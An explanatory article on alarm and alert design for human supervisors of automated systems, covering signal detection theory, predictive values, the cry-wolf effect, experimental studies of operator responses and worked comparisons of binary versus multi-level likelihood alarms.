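# Alert levels for people who supervise automated systems: when an extra warning helps and when it confuses

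## What an alert tells the person who receives it

An alert is any signal that an automated detector sends to a person when something may need attention. With smoke alarms, collision warnings in cars, bedside monitors in hospitals and warning lamps in cockpits, a machine takes the measurements and a person decides what to do. Engineers and psychologists have studied this arrangement for decades, mostly in simulated control rooms and cockpits. Developers now also use it to supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages. Software flags an action the agent proposes, and a human reviewer allows or refuses it.

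Designers of alarm systems must choose how many levels of alert to include. The simplest is a binary alarm system, which has two states, alert and no alert. Many systems add a middle level, often yellow or amber, and a few have four or more levels. The argument for adding levels is that an alert from a binary system conveys little information, as some arithmetic shows.

### From measurement to decision

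A pump in a chemical plant, for example, may have a bearing that is about to fail. A sensor on the housing measures vibration. The detector, here a few lines of software, reduces the vibration to one number and compares it with a threshold. The threshold is the amount of evidence at which the detector moves from one level to the next. A lamp in the control room stays green while the number is below the threshold. If the number goes above it, the lamp turns red and a tone sounds.

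An operator who receives an alert has to decide how to respond, usually in the middle of other work. The operator can comply with the alert, ignore it, or cross-check it by looking at other information to see whether it is true before acting (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*). Cross-checking takes time away from the operator's other tasks. Sometimes there is nothing to check against, as with a remote smoke detector or an icing alert in flight, and the operator has to decide on the alert alone.

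An alert leaves out much of the information in the sensor reading. Swets (1992) observed in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that a threshold converts evidence that varies by degree into a yes or a no. For example, a vibration reading just above the threshold lights the same red lamp as one far above it.

Each event ends in one of four ways. If the bearing is failing, a red lamp is a hit and a green lamp is a miss. If the bearing is sound, a red lamp is a false alert (called a "false alarm" in most of the literature) and a green lamp is a correct rejection.

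### Sensitivity and threshold

Errors happen because good and failing bearings produce some of the same readings. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, explain this with a simplified medical example in which fluid pressure in the eye is used to detect glaucoma. In their invented population, everyone with a pressure below 10 is healthy and everyone above 40 has the disease. Both groups have pressures between 10 and 40, so no threshold can separate them perfectly. A threshold of 20 catches 90% of the people with glaucoma but wrongly flags 50% of the healthy ones. A threshold of 10 catches practically every case but also flags a great many healthy people. A threshold of 35 flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of those with glaucoma.

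Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such yes-or-no decisions, represents this picture as two overlapping bell curves on an axis that runs from weak evidence on the left to strong evidence on the right. The left curve shows how often each reading occurs when nothing is wrong, and the right curve shows the same when there is a real problem. The threshold is a vertical line through both curves. The hit rate is the share of the right curve that lies to the right of the line, and the false-alert rate is the share of the left curve that lies to the right of it.

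The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for recovering it from observed performance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alert rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.99) is about 2.33. The eye-pressure test with 90% hits and 50% false alerts has a d′ of about 1.3. A detector that catches 99% of problems and wrongly flags 1% of normal events has a d′ of about 4.65, which is very good. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, a common source of confusion.)

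Sensitivity and threshold are separate properties, and a designer has much more control over the threshold. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that sensitivity usually depends on the technology, so users can do little to improve it, but anyone with access to the settings can move the threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better detector, with its curves further apart, reduces both.

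### Why most alerts about a rare problem are false

Hit rates and false-alert rates describe the detector. The operator in front of a red lamp needs to know something else, the chance that this alert is true. That chance is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alerts)

Silence has a counterpart, the negative predictive value, or NPV, which is the chance that all is well when no alert comes:

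NPV = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses)

Both depend on the base rate, the share of all events that are real problems. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alert rate and p for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

PPV = H × p ÷ [H × p + F × (1 − p)]

Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is a real problem, and the detector is the very good one above, with 99% hits and 1% false alerts. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are real problems, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 events are normal, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, producing 999 false alerts. The operator therefore sees 1,098 alerts, of which 99 are true, so the PPV is about 9%.

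The detector is working properly. Normal events outnumber real problems 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many more false alerts than true ones. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued similarly that car collisions are so rare that a warning system with a high detection rate and a low false-alert rate can still produce mostly false warnings. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, treated a low PPV as the normal condition of warning systems, even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds.

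Silence is extremely trustworthy in the example, since only 1 of the 98,902 events without an alert involves a problem. This is partly because problems are so rare that even a detector that never gave an alert would have an NPV of 99.9% in the same plant. In experiments with a simulated plant, Manzey and colleagues varied how often faults occurred, which raised the PPV from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowered the NPV from 0.98 to 0.41. As faults became more common, an alert became better evidence of a fault, and silence became worse evidence that there was none.

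People find it hard to work out in their heads how likely an alert is to be true. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) describe an airport scanner that is right 95% of the time, both for bags with a threat and for bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, an alert is only 16% likely to be true, though it is tempting to answer 95%. They then tested which figures help. Sixty participants steered a simulated swarm of drones while an imperfect detector flagged threats in the drones' photographs. Participants who knew the detector's predictive values, or only its overall accuracy, used it more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew its hit and correct-rejection rates. Botzer and colleagues found a compatible result when engineering students chose thresholds for a quality-control detector. No group chose optimally, but the students who received predictive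 values came closest.

Both studies used simulations in which the experimenters knew the base rate exactly. Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate it, and a wrong estimate gives a wrong PPV even if engineers have measured the detector carefully.

### Where designers put the threshold

Moving the threshold changes the PPV a great deal. The table shows the PPV at different thresholds for the same detector (d′ of 4.65) and the same 100,000 events, 100 of which are real problems. Thresholds are measured in standard deviations above the average normal reading, and the figures assume bell curves of equal width.

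| Threshold | Misses | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | fewer than 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 2.33 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 3.09 | 6 | 100 | 49% |
| 3.72 | 18 | 10 | 89% |

A strict threshold cuts the operator's alerts from 1,098 to 92, and nearly all of the 92 are true, but it misses 17 more failures. The high share of true alerts depends on the base rate. If real problems occurred once in 100,000 events, the strictest threshold in the table would give a PPV of about 8%.

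Which row is best depends on what the errors cost. Signal detection theory has an exact answer, which both Botzer and colleagues and Meyer and Kuchar set out. Let β stand for the height of the "problem" curve divided by the height of the "normal" curve at the threshold. A high β means a strict threshold. The best value is:

β* = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alert ÷ cost of a miss]

Each cost is how much worse it is to get that kind of event wrong than to get it right. In the example p is 0.001, so the first bracket is 999. The threshold at 2.33 lies exactly halfway between the two curves, where they are equally high, so β is 1. That setting is right only if a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alert. This ratio may be far too high for a pump bearing and too low for a crack in an aircraft's wing.

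Designers of safety systems tend to set the alert threshold low and accept the false alerts, because a miss can kill people and a false alert wastes a few minutes. But the harm from each kind of error can vary, even for one device. Botzer and colleagues remark that a cook making a stir-fry might want a higher threshold on the smoke alarm. Swets and colleagues give a more serious case, in which laboratories first set the thresholds of HIV antibody tests to screen donated blood, then kept the same thresholds when they began using the tests to diagnose people. A false positive does more harm in diagnosis, where it sends a healthy and frightened person for more tests, than in screening, where it wastes a pint of clean blood.

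Even for the wing, Swets and colleagues doubt that a lenient threshold works, because cracks are so rare that the number of false positives becomes unmanageable. The formula captures only part of this difficulty because it gives every false alert the same weight. Operators who have seen hundreds of false alerts respond to the next alert more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. As a result, they fail to act in time on some correct alerts.

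Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the detector and the operator as a single detection system. They found that the best threshold for the detector alone is not the best for the two together. Designers at the time usually optimised the detector alone. The analysis suggested that they could gain a lot by setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

### Compliance and reliance

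An alert system also affects what people do when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, from reliance, which is leaving the process alone when none comes. The distinction grew out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), whose results suggested that trust in a warning system has two separate dimensions. An operator can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, someone who runs to the pump at every red lamp but also walks over every half hour to feel the housing complies fully but hardly relies on the system.

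In theory, compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the NPV. According to Botzer and colleagues, an operator should act on an alert if the expected value of acting, given the PPV, exceeds that of doing nothing. With a PPV of 9%, there are about ten false alerts for each true one, so acting is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than about ten times as harmful as a needless response. A low PPV alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring alerts. It might be rational to answer every alert at a nuclear plant but none at a biscuit factory. It is less certain that real operators keep compliance and reliance separate in this way. Manzey and colleagues cite some experiments in which false alerts mainly reduced compliance and others in which they reduced reliance as well.

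The rule also assumes that the operator knows nothing beyond the alert. Operators often have other evidence, such as a gauge reading or an odd noise, and the alert should then shift their judgement without replacing it. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which person and detector each have a d′ of 1 and a false alert is half as bad as a miss. Without the detector, the person should conclude there is a problem when their own evidence exceeds −0.69, on an axis where zero is halfway between the two curves. That cut-off should fall to −1.32 after an alert, so that weaker evidence is enough, and rise to 0.31 after silence.

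Combining the two helps less than one might expect. At best, person and detector together reach a d′ of about 1.3. If the detector has a d′ of only 0.5, the pair reaches at most 1.08, barely more than the person alone, and a person who trusts that weak detector too much will do worse than without it. Both figures are upper limits that assume the two sources of evidence are independent once the true state is fixed. They are still a reason not to add a signal on the assumption that it can't hurt, since people may give it the wrong weight.

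### What a level can express

A designer who finds the red lamp too crude can add an alert level, which is another distinct grade of alert. Before choosing its colour, the designer has to decide which of three things it will grade.

An alert level can express how likely it is that the problem is real. Weather forecasts do this when they give a 30% or an 80% chance of rain, because the two forecasts differ only in probability. Researchers call an alert system that works this way a likelihood alarm system. Du and colleagues give the example of a detector that signals a target with either "caution" or "warning", where "warning" means a higher probability. In terms of the two curves, such a system has more than one threshold, and each level has its own PPV.

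A level can also show how serious the problem would be. On many car dashboards the lamp for low oil pressure is red and the lamp for low washer fluid is amber. The colors differ because low oil pressure can wreck the engine and running out of washer fluid won't, not because the amber lamp is less likely to be right.

A level can also express how soon the person has to act. Parking sensors beep faster as the bumper nears a wall because the driver has less time to brake, not because the wall's presence is more certain or a collision would be more serious.

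In practice these meanings overlap. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier collision warning gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensor has made an error or because the hazard goes away by itself. A level meant to indicate "soon" will therefore also mean "perhaps", whether or not the designer intended it. Likelihood can also be high when seriousness is low, or the reverse. A bearing that is almost certainly a little worn and a tank that has a 2% chance of exploding might both be marked yellow, the first because the problem is likely and the second because it is serious.

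The operator's best response to a yellow lamp depends on what yellow means. If it means that the problem may not be real, cross-checking makes sense. If it means that the problem is minor, the operator can finish the current task first. If it means that there is still time, the operator should get ready. An operator who can't tell which meaning applies has to work it out while the pump is still running and other work is waiting. Any added level should therefore be judged by whether the operator can act on it without having to interpret it first.

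## How operators respond to alerts that are often false

An added alert level is worth having only if operators do better with it than with a plain alert. In most experiments on plain alerts, students work with an alert system that is wrong a known share of the time. Their behaviour depends mainly on the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct, and on whether they can check an alert before acting on it.

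### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect takes its name from Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. Getty and colleagues measured in the laboratory how false alerts delay an operator's response. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the results, people mostly responded at once when the PPV was 0.39 or higher (about two in five alerts true), but shifted clearly towards slow responses at 0.25 (one in four), the lowest value in the experiment. The pump detector described earlier has a PPV of 9%, far below that value.

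An operator who ignores every alert about the pump ignores warnings of 99 out of every 100 failing bearings. This can still look reasonable to the operator, because 91% of the alerts are false and ignoring them leaves more time for other work.

### Probability matching and all-or-nothing responding

People who distrust an alert system rarely stop responding to it altogether. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alerts, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students used probability matching, meaning they answered roughly the share of alerts that they expected to be true. The rest answered all of the alerts or none. The alerts also had three levels of urgency, each with its own colour and sound, so the study did not test a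 single kind of alert in isolation.

Matching, or responding to the same percentage of alerts as are true, produces more errors than necessary. Suppose that 70% of alerts are true, that a miss and a needless response are equally bad, and that the operator has no other evidence. An operator who responds to every alert is wrong about the 30% that are false. One who matches responds to 70% of alerts but can't tell which are true, and so ignores 30% of the true alerts (21% of all alerts) and responds to 70% of the false ones (another 21%). Matching therefore gives 42% errors, compared with 30% for always responding.

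The same reasoning works for any PPV. If r is the share of alerts that the operator answers, then:

error rate = PPV × (1 − r) + (1 − PPV) × r

For a given PPV, the error rate is a straight line in r, so it is lowest when the operator answers either every alert or none. The exception is a PPV of 0.5, where every strategy gives 50% errors. The better extreme can change if misses and needless responses are not equally harmful. Suppose a needless response does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 5, and the PPV is 0.3. The average harm per alert is then 1.5 units for ignoring every alert and 0.7 for answering every alert, with matching in between at 1.26.

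The habit also appears outside alerts. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general human tendency to spread choices across options with different probabilities of reward, even when this lowers the total reward. They cite research that treats this tendency as instinctive. With alerts, people may also feel uneasy about doing nothing while a red lamp is on. In the experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to non-valid ones throughout. Non-valid warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display participants were judging.

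### When the operator can't check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments, with 256 students in total, that show how much of this behaviour depends on the operator's circumstances. All four simulated the control room of a chemical plant. About six containers of finished product a minute passed a control station, each staying for five seconds. A detector showed a green light if the product seemed sound and a red light if it didn't. The student could let the container pass or click a button to have it reworked. Meanwhile, the student had to keep ordering chemicals, which involved mental arithmetic.

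Manzey and colleagues gave every group the same mediocre detector, with 80% hits, 40% false alerts and a d′ of 1.09. They varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% in one group to 81% in another, which produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 across the five groups. Students practised on 100 containers and then saw a table of the detector's true record, so they knew how often it was wrong. They earned two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a fault or responded needlessly. They also earned 1.5 points for each correct order of chemicals, and the points determined part of their pay.

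In the first experiment, 56 students had only the light to guide them. By the second block of 100 containers, the group with a PPV of 0.1 responded to only about 16% of its alerts, while the groups at 0.7 and 0.9 responded to almost all of them. Up to a PPV of 0.5, the group averages looked like nearly perfect probability matching, in which people respond to the same share of alerts as are true.

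The averages combined students who behaved quite differently from one another. Of the 56 students, 35 went to an extreme, which Manzey and colleagues defined as answering or ignoring at least 90% of alerts. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, which had 35 students in total, 16 ignored nearly every alert, 3 answered nearly every one, and 16 used a mixture. The students with mixed strategies mostly answered more alerts than matching would predict. At a PPV of 0.5, for example, they answered 66%.

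Manzey's students did far less matching than Bliss and colleagues reported. In the groups with PPVs from 0.3 to 0.7, roughly the range that Bliss and colleagues used, only about half the students had a mixed strategy. The exact figures and the practice that Manzey's students received may have helped them find the better strategy, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. A group's average response rate is poor evidence of what any one operator does. If half the alerts in a control room get a response, each operator might be answering half of them, or one might be answering all of them and another none.

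### When the operator can check

The second experiment, with 80 new students, added a way to cross-check. A student could open a menu and select the container to see a heat image that was always accurate. This took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. No student ignored as many as 90% of the alerts, even in the group where nine out of ten were false, and only two students in the two groups with the lowest PPVs ignored more than half. Cross-checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7. At 0.9, most responses were immediate, but at most 5 of the 16 students answered nearly all alerts without checking.

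Manzey and colleagues expected students to check most at a PPV of 0.5, where an alert is least informative about the true state, and less as the PPV moved towards either extreme. Checking dropped only at high PPVs. Students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container when an alert was 90% likely to be true, but not a 10% risk of letting a bad one pass when it was 90% likely to be false, although either error lost them two points. The chemical-plant story may have made a miss feel more serious. Manzey and colleagues also suggest a more general bias, in which people find it easier to forgive themselves for following an aid that was wrong than for ignoring one that was right.

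As a result, the students judged alerts more accurately when more of the alerts were false. They made the right decision on 98% of alerts when the PPV was 0.1, but on only 82% when it was 0.7, because they trusted the more reliable alerts enough to skip some checks. Checking left them less time for the other task. At PPVs of 0.5 or less, they placed about 61 correct orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

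This "over-checking", as Manzey and colleagues call it, wasn't very wasteful under the experiment's own point system. With a PPV of 0.1, a block contained about 4 true alerts and 38 false ones. Checking them all instead of ignoring them all corrected four decisions, which gained 16 points, but the time it took meant about 14 lost orders, or 21 points. At a PPV of 0.3, the same rough calculation gives a gain of about 58 points for a similar loss, so checking was well worth the time.

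The third experiment made checking harder by requiring its 60 students to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern across PPVs stayed the same, and only 3 students ignored more than 80% of their alerts.

Workload had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. The cry-wolf effect returned at a PPV of 0.1, where the 12 students ignored most alerts and 3 of them ignored over 90%. At 0.7, most responses were now immediate. Checking remained the main response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

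| Experiment | Students | Cross-check | Main response at PPV 0.1 | Main response at PPV 0.7 | Main response at PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Ignore | Comply | Comply |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check | Check | Comply |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check | Check | Comply |
| 4 | 60 | As in 2, with a third task | Ignore | Comply | Comply |

The last two experiments show that operators with time to spare will put up with a slow check, but operators with too many tasks will stop making even a quick one. Adding a button for inspecting the evidence therefore solves the problem only if the operator has time to use it.

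When operators can't check whether an alert is true, Manzey and colleagues recommend not leaving the response up to them. If the PPV is above 0.5, operators will respond to almost every alert anyway, so the response may as well be automated. If the PPV is lower and a miss could be disastrous, operators should be required to respond every time, as airline pilots are when a system warns of an imminent collision with another aircraft. They also mention a likelihood alarm system as an option.

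These recommendations come from experiments in which responding to alerts was easier than in most workplaces. Responding took one click, the check was never wrong, and students knew the exact penalty for each error. Responding to a real alert can mean shutting down a production line, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their students may have complied more readily because they only had to click. They also point out that equal penalties for misses and false alerts may have encouraged students to ignore alerts in the first experiment, whereas in a real plant a miss is usually much worse.

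### How strategies harden with experience

Students in the first of these experiments became more extreme from one block to the next. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, followed this process more closely in 41 university students who steered a simulated drone while an aid announced "danger" or "safe" about four photographs. To check the photographs, students had to switch away from the steering display, which took half a second each way. The aid had a PPV of 70% and an NPV of 84%, but nobody told the students these figures, so they had to learn how reliable the aid was over 100 ten-second trials.

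Students became steadily more willing to act on the aid's output without checking it. They reported a threat without checking on 29% of alerts in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25. When the aid indicated that all was safe, the share who accepted this without checking rose from 44% to 65%. The aid freed their attention for steering, which improved considerably, but their score for detecting threats, the task it was meant to help with, barely changed.

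The students again split into two main groups, which the average of 54% does not show. All 41 had the same equipment and training, but by the end 31 of them were at one extreme or the other. About half of these 31 complied blindly with nearly every alert, and the rest with almost none. At the start, only four students had complied blindly with nearly every alert.

The students did only sixteen minutes of trials, far less than a working life, and received feedback after each trial. An operator who seldom learns which alerts were true may form an equally firm habit with much less reason for it. The same may happen to people who approve an AI agent's actions all day.

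### Do false alerts also damage reliance?

Meyer's theory distinguishes compliance, which is responding when an alert comes, from reliance, which is leaving the process alone when no alert comes. In this theory, false alerts reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance. If this is right, lowering the alert threshold, which produces more false alerts, would reduce compliance somewhat but not reliance.

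In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the theory with 32 undergraduates. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that made 32 errors in 80 trials, all false alerts for one group and all misses for the other. The table shows each group's response time to real failures when the aid gave an alert (or on the matching trials for the group without an aid) and its d′ for detecting failures.

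| Aid | PPV | NPV | Response time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Gives false alerts | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Misses failures | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

As the theory predicts, students whose aid missed some failures responded to its alerts as fast as those with a perfect aid. Students whose aid gave false alerts were slower and less accurate than those with no aid.

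The theory explains operators' behavior before the alerts less well. The false-alert aid never missed a failure, so its users didn't need to check the gauge until they got an alert. Yet their joystick error before any alert or failure averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none, apparently because they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alerts damage reliance as well as compliance, perhaps because a false alert is so noticeable that it makes the whole system seem unreliable.

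Another explanation is that students who glanced at the gauge early may have been preparing to judge an alert that was almost certain to come. This aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues considered a similar explanation, but noted that these students then took longer to decide, so any preparation didn't help. The groups were also small, with eight students in each before the researchers excluded one for very poor steering.

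Other experiments have had mixed results. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alerts reduced reliance. When students couldn't check, everyone in the three groups with the lowest PPVs trusted the green light almost completely. But these groups also had the highest NPVs, so the green light's better record could have masked any harm that false alerts did to reliance. Meyer also tested the question with Wiczorek and Günzler in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and Manzey and colleagues count his later work among the evidence that false alerts can affect both reliance and compliance.

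In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that student pilots in a simulated cockpit complied less with alerts as false ones became more common, but did better on the flying task. Ignoring alerts had apparently freed their attention, whereas the students in Dixon and colleagues' study had lost attention by checking them. The effect of false alerts on the rest of an operator's work may therefore depend on whether the operator ignores the alerts or checks them. Operators may not trust a system's silence, even if the system never misses anything.

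### Errors that make sense to the operator

If noticeable errors are the ones that reduce operators' trust, the kind of error should matter as well as the number. A smoke alarm that goes off at night for no visible reason gives its owner more cause to doubt it than one set off by burnt toast, which is annoying but easy to explain.

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants sequences of images from railway tracks in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. Some of its misses were plausible because the person was small, partly hidden or hard to see against the background, while others were implausible because the person stood in plain view. Müller cites earlier research which found that people distrust a detector and underestimate its reliability when it fails on images that seem easy to them.

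Plausibility affected how participants rated the AI, but the missed person's position relative to the tracks mattered most. Müller had told participants that the AI could not take position into account. They still judged it partly on how dangerous its mistakes were, even though assessing danger was not part of its task.

Müller measured opinions of a system, and people can rate a system poorly but still follow it. The participants also saw every error clearly, unlike an operator who has to find out whether an alert is false. The experiments give some support to the idea that people lose less trust over errors they can understand, but they don't show that operators will answer the next alert faster.

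### Air traffic controllers

Data from working air traffic controllers can help test whether the cry-wolf effect occurs outside the laboratory. Controllers' computers give a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close to each other. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that, in the centres that handle aircraft en route, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low were unnecessary. An earlier report, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), found that controllers did not respond to most alerts.

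Many of the alerts were very brief, and a controller who didn't respond may already have dealt with the problem or seen that there wasn't one. The missing responses therefore may not show a severe cry-wolf effect, even though they look like one. The effect is harmful only if controllers neglect true alerts because they have seen too many false ones.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and worked out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long this took. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but the share differed between facilities. Facilities with more false alerts did not have slower or fewer responses to true alerts, or more cases in which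 aircraft came too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

With only five facilities, differences in traffic or staffing could have hidden a modest effect. Still, the result fits the laboratory evidence better than it first appears to. The controllers' alerts had a PPV of about 0.53, well above the level at which responses slowed in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. Controllers also watch the radar picture whether or not an alert sounds, so they can check an alert with little extra effort. In the simulated plant, students hardly ever ignored alerts with a similar PPV when they could check them.

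Controllers with a less accurate system may be more likely to disregard alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines a system in West African upper airspace that recorded 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. It warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. The risk is even greater for someone watching a remote smoke detector, who has no radar picture to check and must judge each alert by whether earlier ones were true.

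## What an extra level adds, worked through in numbers

The levels of a likelihood alarm system show how probable a real problem is. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) credits the idea to Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988). The designer keeps the same detector and adds a second, higher threshold. Readings between the two thresholds light a yellow lamp, and readings above both light a red one. The detector's sensitivity (d′) and the total number of alerts stay the same.

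### Splitting 68 alerts

Wiczorek and colleagues compared three versions of one detector in a simulated chemical plant. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty, and the detector had a d′ of 1.7. Each version gave 68 alerts. The binary system had only a red lamp, the three-level system added yellow, and the four-level system added yellow and amber. One can work out how many true and false alerts the operator sees, rounded to whole containers, from the published share of true alerts at each level (its PPV).

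| System | Lamp | Containers | Faulty | Sound | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 29 | 39 | 0.43 |
| Three-level | Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.88 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 37 | 0.29 |
| Four-level | Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.88 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 28 | 0.18 |

The other 32 containers get a green light in all three systems, and one of them is faulty.

The binary alert's PPV of 0.43 is the weighted average of the PPVs of the levels that replace it, so red can be more trustworthy than the binary alert only if yellow is less trustworthy. In the three-level system, a container with a yellow lamp has a 29% chance of being faulty. A container picked at random has a 30% chance, so the yellow lamp gives the operator almost no information. In the four-level system, yellow means an 18% chance, so it is evidence that the container is sound, even though it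 counts as an alert. This happens because the lowest threshold is so lenient that more than half of the sound containers exceed it.

### When to act on an alert

Suppose the operator can only respond or do nothing, and has no evidence apart from the lamp. Doing nothing is a mistake if the problem is real, so its average cost is the probability of a problem times the cost of a miss. Responding is a mistake if there is no problem, so its average cost is the probability of no problem times the cost of a false response. Responding is cheaper when:

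probability of a problem > cost of a false response ÷ (cost of a false response + cost of a miss)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. B corresponds to the loss from a miss and H to the loss from a false response. The rule assumes that no further test is available.

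If missing a problem and responding unnecessarily are equally bad, the operator should respond when the probability of a problem is above 0.5. The cut-off falls to 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as an unnecessary response.

If a missed fault and a needless response count as equally bad, an operator of the binary system does best to ignore every alert, because a red lamp is more likely to be false than true. This gives 30 errors, the same as if there were no detector and the operator never responded. The three-level system cuts the total to 18. The operator responds to the 16 red lamps, 2 of them needlessly, and misses the 15 faults marked yellow and the one marked green. The fourth level doesn't reduce the total further. Half of the 18 amber alerts are true, so the operator makes nine errors by either responding to them all or ignoring them all.

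If a miss counts four times as much as a false response, the operator of the binary system should respond to every red lamp. The 39 false responses and one miss give a total of 43. The three-level system's yellow lamp doesn't help, because its PPV of 0.29 is also above the cut-off of 0.2. The operator responds to both colours, and the total is again 43. Adding a fourth level does help, because the yellow lamp's PPV is then 0.18, which is below the cut-off, and the operator can ignore it. The total falls to 39, from 11 false responses and seven misses.

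The table gives the lowest possible cost per 100 containers, where a false response costs 1. The figures are calculated from the published settings and assume an ideal operator. The last column is for a different binary system, whose single threshold lies where the four-level system changes from yellow to amber.

| Cost of a miss | Binary | Three-level | Four-level | Binary with stricter threshold |
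|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 41 | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 43 | 43 | 39 | 39 |
| 5 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 46 |

An extra level helps an ideal operator only if it changes the best action. The three-level system improves on the original binary one when a miss is about as bad as a false response or twice as bad, but when a miss is at least about 2.5 times as bad, the operator should respond to both colours. The fourth level is useful when a miss is between 1 and about 4.7 times as bad as a false response. Above that, the operator should respond to every alert.

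### Whether one better threshold would do

In the first four rows of the table, the stricter binary system does as well as the four-level one. It lights a red lamp for 34 containers, 23 of them faulty. An operator with only two actions must divide the levels into those that call for a response and those that don't, and one well-placed threshold makes the same division. The four-level system's advantage over the original binary system therefore comes from the position of one of its thresholds. Wiczorek and colleagues considered the same explanation for their results, since participants with the four-level system may have used only its middle threshold.

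If operators can only respond or do nothing, a designer who knows the costs and the base rate can often get the same benefit by moving the threshold. This also spares the operator 34 yellow lamps that require no action. But one threshold isn't enough in three situations.

The harm from a wrong decision can vary from one event to the next. For instance, doctors should treat a suspected disease on weaker evidence if the patient could die before the next examination. Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, cite a study of adults with HIV in which clinicians had no further test available. The clinicians put the probability of disease needed to start treatment at 51.4% for a very stable patient and 0% for a very unstable one. No single cut-off on a laboratory report would suit both kinds of patient.

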